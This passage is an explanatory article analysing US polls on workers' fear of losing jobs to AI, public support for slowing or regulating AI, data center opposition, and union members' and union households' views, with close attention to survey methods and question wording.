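# Polls of workers and union members on AI, jobs and regulation

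## How worried workers are about losing their jobs to AI

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked American workers, voters and union members what they think artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs, and whether government should regulate the technology or slow it down. Employers and labor economists read these polls, and so do people who want AI constrained for other reasons, such as a fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. Most adults hold a job or live with someone who does, so if fear of losing work leads people to support limits on AI, campaigners for limits have a very large number of potential supporters.

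For job worry to constrain AI, workers would have to feel threatened and back limits as a result, and unions or some other body would have to organise that support. Enough people would also have to turn it into political demand, meaning support they act on by voting, signing, organising or ranking AI above other issues. Support already looks broad. In September 2026, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad one, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). But "limits" can mean either workplace rules or development limits. Workplace rules govern how employers use AI, for instance by requiring a human to make the final decision on a firing. Development limits restrict the building of AI itself, for instance through mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems. A worker who fears replacement might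 strongly want workplace rules but have no view on development limits.

The share of workers who feel threatened by AI ranges from 3% to more than half, depending on what the pollster asks.

### How the polls reach people

Most of the surveys below use random selection. A probability panel is a standing group of respondents recruited at random, so nearly everyone in the population could have been invited. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, recruits its panel by writing to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service list that covers 90% to 98% of the population. Members of an opt-in panel, such as the polling firm YouGov's, sign themselves up.

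Pollsters of both kinds then weight the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily and people from over-represented groups less, until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and party. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured. If the people who volunteer for online surveys are unusually comfortable with technology, an opt-in sample with the right mix of ages could still understate worry about AI. Random recruitment reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because most people decline the invitation. In Pew's main survey of workers, the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or later dropped out.

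The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone would move a result 19 times in 20. For a share near 50%, it is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, in percentage points. That gives 1.7 points for the 3,488 adults in a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), which reported 1.8 because weighting widens the margin. Weighting can widen it much more. Quinnipiac University, which telephones random numbers, interviewed 1,397 adults in March 2026 and published a margin of 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 from the formula. For the 800 of those adults who had jobs, the published margin was 4.3 points. None of these margins accounts for errors caused by badly worded questions.

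### What workers expect for themselves

Pew's October 2024 survey of 5,273 employed adults is the most detailed of the worker surveys. It found that 52% felt worried about how AI may be used in the workplace, while 36% felt hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited (respondents could pick more than one feeling) (Lin and Parker, 2025, *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*).

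That 52% could include workers who feel secure in their jobs but worry about AI for other reasons, such as a nurse who dislikes the thought of software setting her shifts. Pew's next question, on long-run job prospects, comes closer to measuring personal job worry, the fear that a worker or someone in the worker's household will lose a job or job opportunities to AI. On that question, 32% expected AI to bring fewer opportunities for them, 6% expected more, 31% expected little difference and 13% weren't sure. The remaining 17% had not heard of AI use in the workplace, so among workers who had, about 39% expected fewer opportunities.

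Worry about AI hardly varied with income, but 37% of lower-income workers expected it to lead to fewer job opportunities, compared with 33% of middle-income and 26% of upper-income workers. About half or more of every age group felt worried. Workers under 30 were more likely to feel overwhelmed (40%, compared with about three in ten older workers). Workers under 50 were more likely to feel excited than those 50 and older (32% compared with 24%).

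Graduates were more worried than other workers (57% against 48%) but also more hopeful (44% against 30%). This may be partly because more of them had heard of AI at work (91% against 76%). Workers with a postgraduate degree were less worried about their own prospects, with only 24% expecting fewer opportunities.

### Whether the most exposed workers worry most

Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. workers are more exposed to AI on their jobs?* (2023) found that workers in the industries most exposed to AI were more likely than others to think it would help them more than hurt them. "Exposure" means how much of a job's work AI could take over or assist, and office jobs score high on it. About a fifth of workers were in high-exposure jobs. According to Job Market Monitor (2023), which excerpted the report, these included 27% of workers with a bachelor's degree, 12% of those with only a high school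 diploma, and a somewhat larger share of women than men. The most exposed jobs paid an average of $33 an hour, and the least exposed paid $20. Government Technology's *Is AI Coming for Your Job?* described lower-paid workers with little contact with AI as somewhat more wary.

Pew conducted that survey of roughly 11,000 adults between December 12 and 18, 2022, as Quartz noted, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Few of them can have had much experience of what it could do.

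Later surveys, by contrast, found more pessimism among workers who use AI more. In Pew's October 2024 survey, 42% of workers who did at least some of their work with AI expected it to mean fewer job opportunities for themselves, compared with 30% of other workers. They were also more likely to expect more opportunities (15% against 5%). Much of the gap in pessimism arises because 21% of the other workers had not heard of AI use in the workplace and so made no forecast. Excluding them raises the 30% to about 38%. Gallup has since surveyed employed adults in four waves. Using these data, Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, found that people who use AI daily or several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year. Workers in occupations where AI can do more of the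 tasks are also more fearful, and the gap between them and other workers began to widen in early 2026.

Pew in 2022 compared industries and asked about help and harm, whereas Gallup compared occupations and asked about job elimination, so their results don't show a clear reversal on the same question. Many exposed workers still see a benefit. In a June 2026 poll that Ipsos ran for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would help them with work and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less (Ipsos, *American workers assess AI impact*, 2026). Exposure also doesn't determine how an individual worker feels. Makridis found that employees who strongly agreed that they felt respected at work, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were six or seven points less likely to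 report fear of displacement.

### How far the fear has grown

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, which makes change hard to track. Gallup is an exception, as it has asked a question about technology in general since before ChatGPT.

In August 2023, 22% of U.S. workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. Between 2017 and 2021, the share had ranged from 13% to 17%. Almost all of the increase came from college-educated workers, among whom the share rose from 8% to 20% in two years. It stayed at 24% among workers without a degree. More workers in 2023 worried about losing benefits (31%) or taking a pay cut (24%), and about as many worried about being laid off (20%).

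The share of U.S. workers who fear losing their jobs to technology reached 27% in 2026, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026) called this a new high. This time, worry rose among workers with and without degrees (Bernama, *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi*, 2026).

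A seven-point rise in one year implies about 20% in 2025, slightly below 2023. So the fear jumped when ChatGPT arrived, changed little for two years, and then jumped again, rather than rising steadily as the technology improved. That pattern could be chance in a single series, but Quinnipiac's telephone poll shows much the same path after 2023. The share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The fall to 21% is within the margin of error, but the rise that followed was nine points, and chance alone would usually produce a difference of at most five or six points between those two polls.

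The figures are lower when Gallup asks employees how likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their job within five years. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported that 18% of 23,717 employees thought this very or somewhat likely in February 2026. Among those whose employer had adopted AI, 23% did. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) put the overall figure at 15% in 2025, and with a margin of error of 0.9 points, the increase is small but real. In most waves since 2023, only 3% to 4% of workers said "very likely".

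The share of workers who feel most secure has changed more. In 2023, about six in ten thought they were "not at all likely" to lose their job to AI, according to Newswav's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*. By 2025 this had fallen to half, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Many workers seem to have gone from ruling it out to thinking it unlikely.

### What people expect for the country

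Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country than worry about losing their own. In Pew's June 2026 survey of all adults, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Only 5% expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64.

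Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of respondents expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Among Generation Z, its youngest group, the share was 81%. CBS News (2026), polling with YouGov in May, also found that most people of all ages expected fewer jobs, but in that poll the young were less pessimistic than their elders. The two pollsters that recruit at random agree that the young are more pessimistic, and I would give them more weight than YouGov's opt-in panel, though differences in wording or age bands could also explain the conflict.

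In June 2026, 53% of adults worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37% did not, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Worry was fairly even across age, sex and education but differed more by party, with 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried. The poll surveyed 4,531 adults from a probability panel, and Ipsos (2026) gave its margin of error as 1.5 points.

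This figure is much higher than Quinnipiac's 30%, perhaps mostly because the question covers more jobs. If someone in a two-earner home had a 30% chance of worrying about each job, independently of the other, the chance of worrying about at least one would be 51%. In practice the worries aren't independent, and the poll included retired people with working children at home, but the arithmetic shows how adding one phrase to a question can turn a minority into a majority.

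| Source and date | Who answered | What they reported | Time span | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makridis, Gallup, 2023–2026 | Workers | Own job "very likely" to go | 5 years | 3–4% in most waves |
| Kemp, Gallup, February 2026 | Workers | Own job very or somewhat likely to go | 5 years | 18% |
| Saad, Gallup, 2026 | Workers | Worry that technology could make own job obsolete | Near future | 27% |
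| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Workers | Concern that AI may make own job obsolete | None given | 30% |
| Lin and Parker, Pew, October 2024 | Workers | Expect fewer opportunities for themselves | Long run | 32% |
| Reuters, with Ipsos, June 2026 | Adults | Worry about own or household member's job | None given | 53% |
| O'Brien and Sanders, Fox News poll, March 2026 | Registered voters | Expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates | 5 years | About 60% |
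| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Adults | Expect fewer job opportunities for people | None given | 70% |
| McClain and Park, Pew, June 2026 | Adults | Expect fewer US jobs | 20 years | 71% |

### Why the two answers differ so much

People are more pessimistic about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own, and this accounts for most of the gap between the national and personal results. The national questions went to all adults and the personal ones only to workers, but workers are as pessimistic about the country as everybody else. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities. Some questions asked about the next 20 years and others about the next five, which must explain some of the gap. But over the same five years, about six in ten voters in the Fox News poll expected a net loss of jobs, while 18% of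 employees in Gallup's poll thought their own job was likely to disappear.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quoted Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics there, who called the pattern a "Workforce Paradox". A year later, Triantoro added that people seem readier to predict a harder labor market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. That kind of wishful thinking is plausible, but the numbers can be explained without it. If every worker expected AI to eliminate one job in ten at random, they would all tell a pollster that they expected fewer jobs, and could truthfully add that their own would probably survive. The number of jobs can also fall because employers stop hiring, which threatens job seekers more than current employees.

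I suspect experience with AI matters as well. In October 2024, 63% of workers used AI little or not at all in their jobs. These workers probably judge the country's prospects from the news and their own from daily work that hardly involves AI. The higher fear among frequent users, and in workplaces that have adopted AI, fits this explanation. If it is right, workers' worry about their own jobs should keep rising as more employers adopt AI. That worry has risen so far, but the gap between the national and personal answers in Quinnipiac's polls still grew from 35 points in 2025 to 40 in 2026.

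How many people might push for limits on AI therefore depends on which belief moves them to act. If they act only when their own job seems to be at stake, the potential group is around three workers in ten, few of whom think the loss very likely. If a bad outlook for the country is enough, it is seven adults in ten. Gallup's panel, which surveys the same workers repeatedly, offers one hint about what personal fear leads to. Makridis found that when workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, they were less engaged in their work and 4.1 points more likely to be looking for another job, a step they can take without asking anything of a union or a government.

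## Public support for slowing or regulating AI

Far more Americans support limits on AI than fear for their own jobs. In most of the 2026 polls described below, six or seven in ten respondents thought AI was moving too fast or that the government had done too little to regulate it. But that share can change by 20 points or more depending on which other answers the pollster offers. The clearest example comes from an advocacy group that publishes its full question wording.

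### The AI Policy Institute's polls

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, in 2023 to press for policies against catastrophic risks from AI, including human extinction. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI said it aimed to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to pressure lawmakers. It noted that most public discussion was about jobs and said it would focus on preventing catastrophe instead. YouGov conducted AIPI's first poll online in July 2023. Of the 1,001 voters surveyed, 72% preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up.

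For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The survey went beyond a general question about speed. Many of its questions were forced choices between two stated positions, though respondents could also answer "not sure."

In the main questions, respondents compared three policies two at a time. With no regulation, only the users of AI would be held responsible for illegal activity. The other two policies would limit development. Mandatory standards would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as someone using AI to make a bioweapon or the AI evading human control. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

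Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A journalist could therefore report either 21% or 63% support for the ban from the same interviews, depending on which alternative it was compared with.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which contain the full wording and results, show that all 1,007 respondents answered all three questions. The ban was picked by 63% over no regulation and by 21% over standards. So at least 42% of voters, or two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters, preferred it to no regulation but didn't pick it over standards. These answers are consistent for someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. A question with two options shows only which one a person ranks higher, so a large vote for a ban may mostly express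 dislike of the alternative. AIPI also interprets its result as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

The 21% could also be too low. The standards option included safeguards that would stop AI from evading human control, which AIPI itself describes as an unsolved problem. A voter who believed these safeguards would work had little reason to want a ban. If the question had mentioned that the problem is unsolved, more people might have chosen the ban.

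Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI, was conditional in a similar way. Asked to choose between local data centers with no AI-specific rules and no new data centers, 57% chose no new data centers and 21% chose allowing them. When the data centers came with rules for the AI systems inside them, 38% chose no new data centers and 47% chose allowing them. The rules included job protections such as retraining, the only policy in the poll aimed at workers who lose jobs to AI. AIPI bundled these protections with safety and transparency requirements, so the effect of the job protections alone is unknown.

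### Agreeing with a statement

The highest figures in AIPI's poll came from agree-or-disagree statements. Eighty-six percent of respondents supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 6% opposed it. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

That second statement is similar to the temporary ban, which only 21% preferred to mandatory standards. "Smarter than humans" and "more powerful than today's" are different thresholds, but most of the 61-point gap probably comes from the form of the question. Respondents to the statement weren't shown a competing policy or an argument against it. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

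People's tendency to agree with poll statements can't explain all of the agreement, since they do reject statements they find extreme. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, 50% disagreed and 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. The 86% support for an off switch is good evidence that few people oppose one, but weak evidence of how much supporters would give up to get it.

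### Whether the sponsor's wording produces the majority

A group that campaigns for regulation can word its questions to make regulation attractive without falsifying any answers. AIPI replies that it asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. AIPI also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but YouGov used identical wording, so this tested AIPI's panels rather than its questions.

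The eight versions are a fairer test, but a weaker one than they first appear. AIPI says its central questions present regulation "with the counterargument attached", but in its published wording the three pairings contain no argument against standards, such as their cost or a slower pace of innovation. Support was generally lower where AIPI did give the critics' case, at 59% for government testing of models for national security risks, 65% for a formal safety review and 71% for compulsory testing before release. Responses also varied with the alternative offered. Only 8% chose no regulation over standards, but 22% preferred voluntary to required review and 24% preferred company-led to government-led standards.

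AIPI also refers to split-sample experiments, in which different people see different versions of a question, but its tables show that nearly everyone in the sample answered all eight versions. People who have just endorsed one kind of safety review may want to stay consistent when they reach the next. AIPI did not include its question on developing shared safety standards with other countries among the eight. On that question, 55% supported developing such standards and 26% opposed it.

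Even so, supporters of oversight outnumbered opponents by more than two to one in every version. The wording seems to affect the size of the majority more than whether there is one, at least among the wordings AIPI chose to try.

### What pollsters with no stake have found

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, run the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which does not campaign on AI. In September 2026 the center surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly.

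Other pollsters have asked about the pace of AI with similar results, although only some let people say they weren't sure. The Economist and YouGov offered three answers in their poll of May 9–11, and 71% chose "too fast". When they included a "don't know" option three weeks later, 12% chose it and 65% said "too quickly".

| Source and 2026 date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
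|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Labow and Fortune, AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported | 65% |

Among people who gave an opinion, 71% said "too fast" in the first Economist/YouGov poll and 74% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra option is therefore enough to explain the drop, and there is no sign that people had become more relaxed about AI. The wording of the question also changed slightly, so the two polls are not perfectly comparable.

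Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) recorded 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%. Excluding unsure respondents raises Pew's figure to 75% but hardly changes AP-NORC's. Opinion may have softened between February and September, or people with no firm view may choose "about right" when they have to answer, although the first Economist/YouGov poll offers little evidence for this second explanation.

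AP-NORC also asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated protecting workers as extremely or very important, and about as many gave that rating to keeping AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they could have called all of them important. AIPI's agree/disagree statements have the same weakness. The gap of roughly 30 points between protecting workers and promoting innovation is more informative than either figure alone, because people rated both on the same scale.

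People who want to protect workers could favor workplace rules, limits on AI development, both, or just more money for retraining. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, is similarly ambiguous. The center surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability panel in June and July. Of these, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Respondents may have had various harms in mind. More of them expected AI to be bad for privacy (69%) and for children's safety online (61%) than for jobs (58%).

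Some evidence suggests that people connect job losses with the companies that build AI, not only with the employers who adopt it. In a May CBS News poll, 78% of adults said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, while 68% said they were trying to make tasks easier. People who blame developers might support limits on them, but the question didn't cover limits.

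These polls support AIPI's broad finding that most people want more control over AI, but not its claim that partisan differences are negligible. In AIPI's poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards over no regulation. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on the pace of AI, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too quickly". Annenberg found the same gap on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying it was too weak. Democrats and Republicans do agree on broad goals, including human control and protecting workers, and AIPI's questions may have been closer to those goals.

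The polls also disagree about whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. In AIPI's sample, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Fortune reported that in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, and Annenberg found young adults much more likely than the oldest group to expect AI to harm the country. As in the polls on jobs, young people were more anxious in polls that recruited at random than in those that used opt-in panels, so AIPI's figures may understate young people's support for limits.

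### How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

People call AI regulation urgent when pollsters ask about it on its own. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reported in May that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. But voters can consider many issues urgent, and politicians respond more readily to those that decide votes. AIPI conceded at its launch in 2023 that AI was less salient than other political topics. In its June 2026 poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important issue.

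The economy and the cost of living ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to an AP-NORC survey reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy was also the top issue for voters as a whole in Pew's October survey, according to Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

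Voters gave much the same answer at the election. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported on a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. If each voter named one issue, about three in ten chose from all other issues combined, including immigration, health care and AI.

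These rankings could hide some concern about AI. A worker who fears replacement by software might well answer "the economy". Some pollsters also leave AI off the list, as The Economist and YouGov did in May when they gave people 15 issues to choose from. Inflation came first in that poll with 31%, followed by jobs and the economy with 15%.

Data centers are the part of the AI industry that has most clearly become an election issue. Large majorities of midterm voters opposed building them in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that few ballots included a measure on data centers. But the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned on hard-line positions against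 data centers.

Those victories don't show that the data center issue won votes, because the candidates might have won anyway. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reported that voters in NBC's exit polls preferred Democrats on almost every issue. Opposition to a data center also doesn't necessarily express a wish to limit AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026, while the share who thought AI regulation too weak went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. If a general wish to restrain AI were driving the opposition, the two would probably have risen together. Electricity bills are one likely alternative explanation, since 38% of adults in the spring survey expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs.

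Voters who do care about AI may also not know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. But a Fox News (2026) poll in April found that 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans. Those two answers covered 97% of voters, which suggests that Fox, unlike AP-NORC, didn't offer "neither" as an option.

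In a CBS News poll in May, two-thirds of adults doubted that U.S. government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. In an earlier Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. People who want regulation but expect it to fail have less reason to vote or campaign for it.

### Whether worried workers supply the support

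All of these polls sampled adults or voters, many of whom don't work. AIPI's tables break the answers down by sex, party, race, education, age and past vote, but not by employment or worry about jobs. Education is the nearest substitute. Most voters with and without a college degree chose mandatory standards over the ban, but 25% of those without a degree preferred the ban, compared with 13% of graduates.

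In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 9–11, 71% of adults thought AI was moving too fast, while 51% were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their family depended on. Therefore, at least roughly 20% of adults thought AI was moving too fast but were only slightly worried about those jobs, or not worried at all.

Annenberg came closer to testing whether people who worry about losing work to AI want more regulation. In February and March 2026 it asked the same 1,330 adults about regulation and about their own jobs. Of these, 29% were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Since 30% of the sample weren't working, that is about 41% of those who were. Annenberg published both sets of answers by party, age and use of AI, but did not report views on regulation by how worried people were about their jobs.

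Democrats were more worried about their jobs than Republicans (35% against 21%) and more likely to think that the government had done too little to regulate AI (77% against 53%). Worry and support for stronger regulation did not rise together across age groups. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried (44%) and the least likely to think regulation too weak (57%), while people 65 and older were the least worried (8%) and the most likely to think it too weak (73%).

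Within each age group, workers who fear for their jobs may still want more regulation than other workers do. But 73% of the people 65 and older weren't working. At least 46% of that age group both had no job to lose to AI and thought the government had done too little about it, a minimum that assumes the smallest possible overlap between those two groups.

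## What union members and union households say

Unions could turn workers' worries about AI into bargaining demands and lobbying, but few of the workers most exposed to it belong to a union. Unions represented about 16.5 million U.S. workers in 2025, or 11.2% of the total, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). They represented about 36% of employees in education, training and libraries, but 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% of those in finance.

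The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, represents nearly 15 million workers. It launched its Workers First Initiative on AI on October 15, 2025. In *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*, the human resources association SHRM called the initiative the labor movement's first comprehensive effort to set principles for AI in workplaces. In *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025), the federation asks for worker input in research and development as well as in deployment and contract bargaining. Such input could influence what companies build, but it is not a limit on how powerful AI may become.

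### The AFL-CIO's poll

In May 2026 the AFL-CIO published a poll on the initiative, conducted by David Binder Research. The federation's press release, *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, presented the results as the views of "working people". But the sample consisted of registered voters, according to *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, by the left-wing news site People's World. Some didn't have jobs, since the release gives one result only for "those currently working".

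Accounts of the sample size conflict. People's World reported 1,164 voters, including an oversample of 364 union members, while other coverage gave 1,588 respondents. (In an oversample, the pollster deliberately interviews more people from a small group than its share of the population would call for, then counts each of them less in the overall results.) The published margin of error, 2.9 points, fits either figure. The standard formula gives that margin for 1,164 people with no allowance for weighting, or for 1,588 people with a modest allowance.

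Almost everyone supported most of the proposals in the poll. Ninety-five percent wanted a human to make the final decision on matters affecting an individual's employment, 94% said workers should know if AI is monitoring them, and 92% favored guardrails against misuse of AI in the workplace. Strengthening union contracts in general had the least support, at about 75%. Support was similarly lopsided on the AI Policy Institute's off-switch question, which included no competing policy.

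Only 7% of respondents with jobs said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors their work, and 70% said it hadn't. The AFL-CIO called this a 10-to-1 gap between what workers expect and what employers tell them. But some of the 70% presumably work for employers who don't use AI to monitor anyone, so the result can't show how common secret monitoring is.

Neither the AFL-CIO nor People's World describes any question about slowing AI, setting safety standards for the most advanced systems or banning more powerful ones. On the closest item, 85% wanted workers to have a say in how technology for their work is designed and developed. A warehouse worker could want a say in the design of her wrist scanner and have no opinion about OpenAI's next model. Nearly everything else the poll tested was a workplace rule.

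The AFL-CIO also commissioned a poll of voters from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 85% agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, 79% opposed using AI without meaningful human oversight, and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it. Support was 9 to 16 points higher on the nearest equivalent questions in the Binder poll. Differences in wording and method can produce gaps that large, so the 95% isn't a precise measure of support.

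Democrats and Republicans differed by only three to six points on transparency, human oversight and worker voice, according to the AFL-CIO. They differed by 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll on whether AI is developing too fast. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but Republican and Democratic workers may find it easier to agree on workplace rules than on a slowdown.

### Trust in unions on AI

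In the AFL-CIO's poll, 38% of voters gave unions a positive score on dealing with AI's threat to jobs, and 12% gave them a negative one. Positive scores were much lower for the Democratic Party (17%), the Republican Party (10%) and employers (6%). Unions' lead was especially large among independents, 43% of whom scored them positively. The AFL-CIO said that working people "overwhelmingly" trust unions to deliver protections from AI, but 38% is not a majority, and half of the voters gave unions neither a positive nor a negative score.

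Unions are much more popular in general than on AI. Gallup (2026) found in August that 71% of Americans approved of labor unions and 21% disapproved. Approval doesn't always mean wanting unions to have more power, though. Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026) noted that 52% of Republicans in that poll approved of unions, but only 19% wanted them to have more influence and 49% wanted them to have less.

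AP-NORC found low trust in both parties on AI, which gives unions an opportunity. In an August 2025 survey of 2,473 workers by the AFL-CIO and David Binder Research, 51% of those who trusted neither party trusted unions, according to slides published by the Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU). The question asked about overall trust and did not mention AI.

All of these figures describe what workers or voters in general think of unions. The AFL-CIO has published little on what members themselves think about AI. If the Binder poll did include 364 union members, the margin of error for them alone would be about five points before weighting, which is small enough to report their answers on every item. The press release gives one result for union households, meaning homes where at least one person belongs to a union. They saw AI about equally as an issue of privacy (+62) and of freedom (+61), while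 independents saw it much more as an issue of privacy (+61) than of freedom (+22). Scores like these are usually the share who agree minus the share who disagree. This result helps a campaign choose its slogans, but it doesn't show whether union households want more regulation than other people do.

### Why independent polls rarely report on members

An ordinary national poll includes too few union members to measure their views precisely. If a tenth of the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents belonged to a union, the result for members would be based on about 100 people, and the standard formula would give a margin of error of about 10 points. The formula gives 3.1 points for the full sample, but the institute reported 4.2 because of weighting. Widening the members' margin in the same proportion makes it about 13 points. If 60% of members in such a poll wanted AI slowed down, the true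 figure could easily be anywhere from 47% to 73%.

Comparing members with non-members is even harder, because both groups' figures are uncertain. In the same example, the gap would have to be about 14 points before a pollster could confidently distinguish it from chance. Political differences between the two groups are often smaller than that.

Union households are easier to study because they are more numerous, particularly in a heavily unionised state. Siena Research Institute (2026) surveyed 1,120 registered voters in New York in June, and 25% of them lived in union households. One question concerned a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers, which the state legislature had just passed. Among all voters, 46% thought it would be good for New York and 21% thought it would be bad. (WSHU (2026), a public radio station, reported that a majority favored it, but 46% is a plurality.)

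| View of the moratorium | Union households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Good for New York | 58% | 42% |
| Bad for New York | 20% | 21% |
| In the middle | 12% | 19% |
| Don't know or no opinion | 10% | 17% |

The 16-point gap in support is about twice what chance would usually produce with groups of this size. Party doesn't seem to explain it, since the Democratic candidate for governor led by 20 points in both kinds of household in the same poll. Opposition to the moratorium was also the same in both. The gap arose entirely because more people in other households took a middle position or had no opinion, so union households may simply have heard more about the issue.

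The result is still surprising, because a pause on data centers would mean less work for some union members. But most of New York's union households probably don't depend on construction, and electricity bills may have mattered more to them than AI did.

### Members who build data centers and members whom AI might replace

Data centers employ electricians, plumbers and ironworkers now, but the AI that runs in them may later take work from other union members. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cited a contractors' survey estimating that union labor accounts for about a third of data center construction, three times its share of all construction. North America's Building Trades Unions, the federation of construction unions, reached record membership in 2025. In April 2026 it signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle to build the Stargate data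 center campus in Michigan, where about 700 union tradespeople were soon at work.

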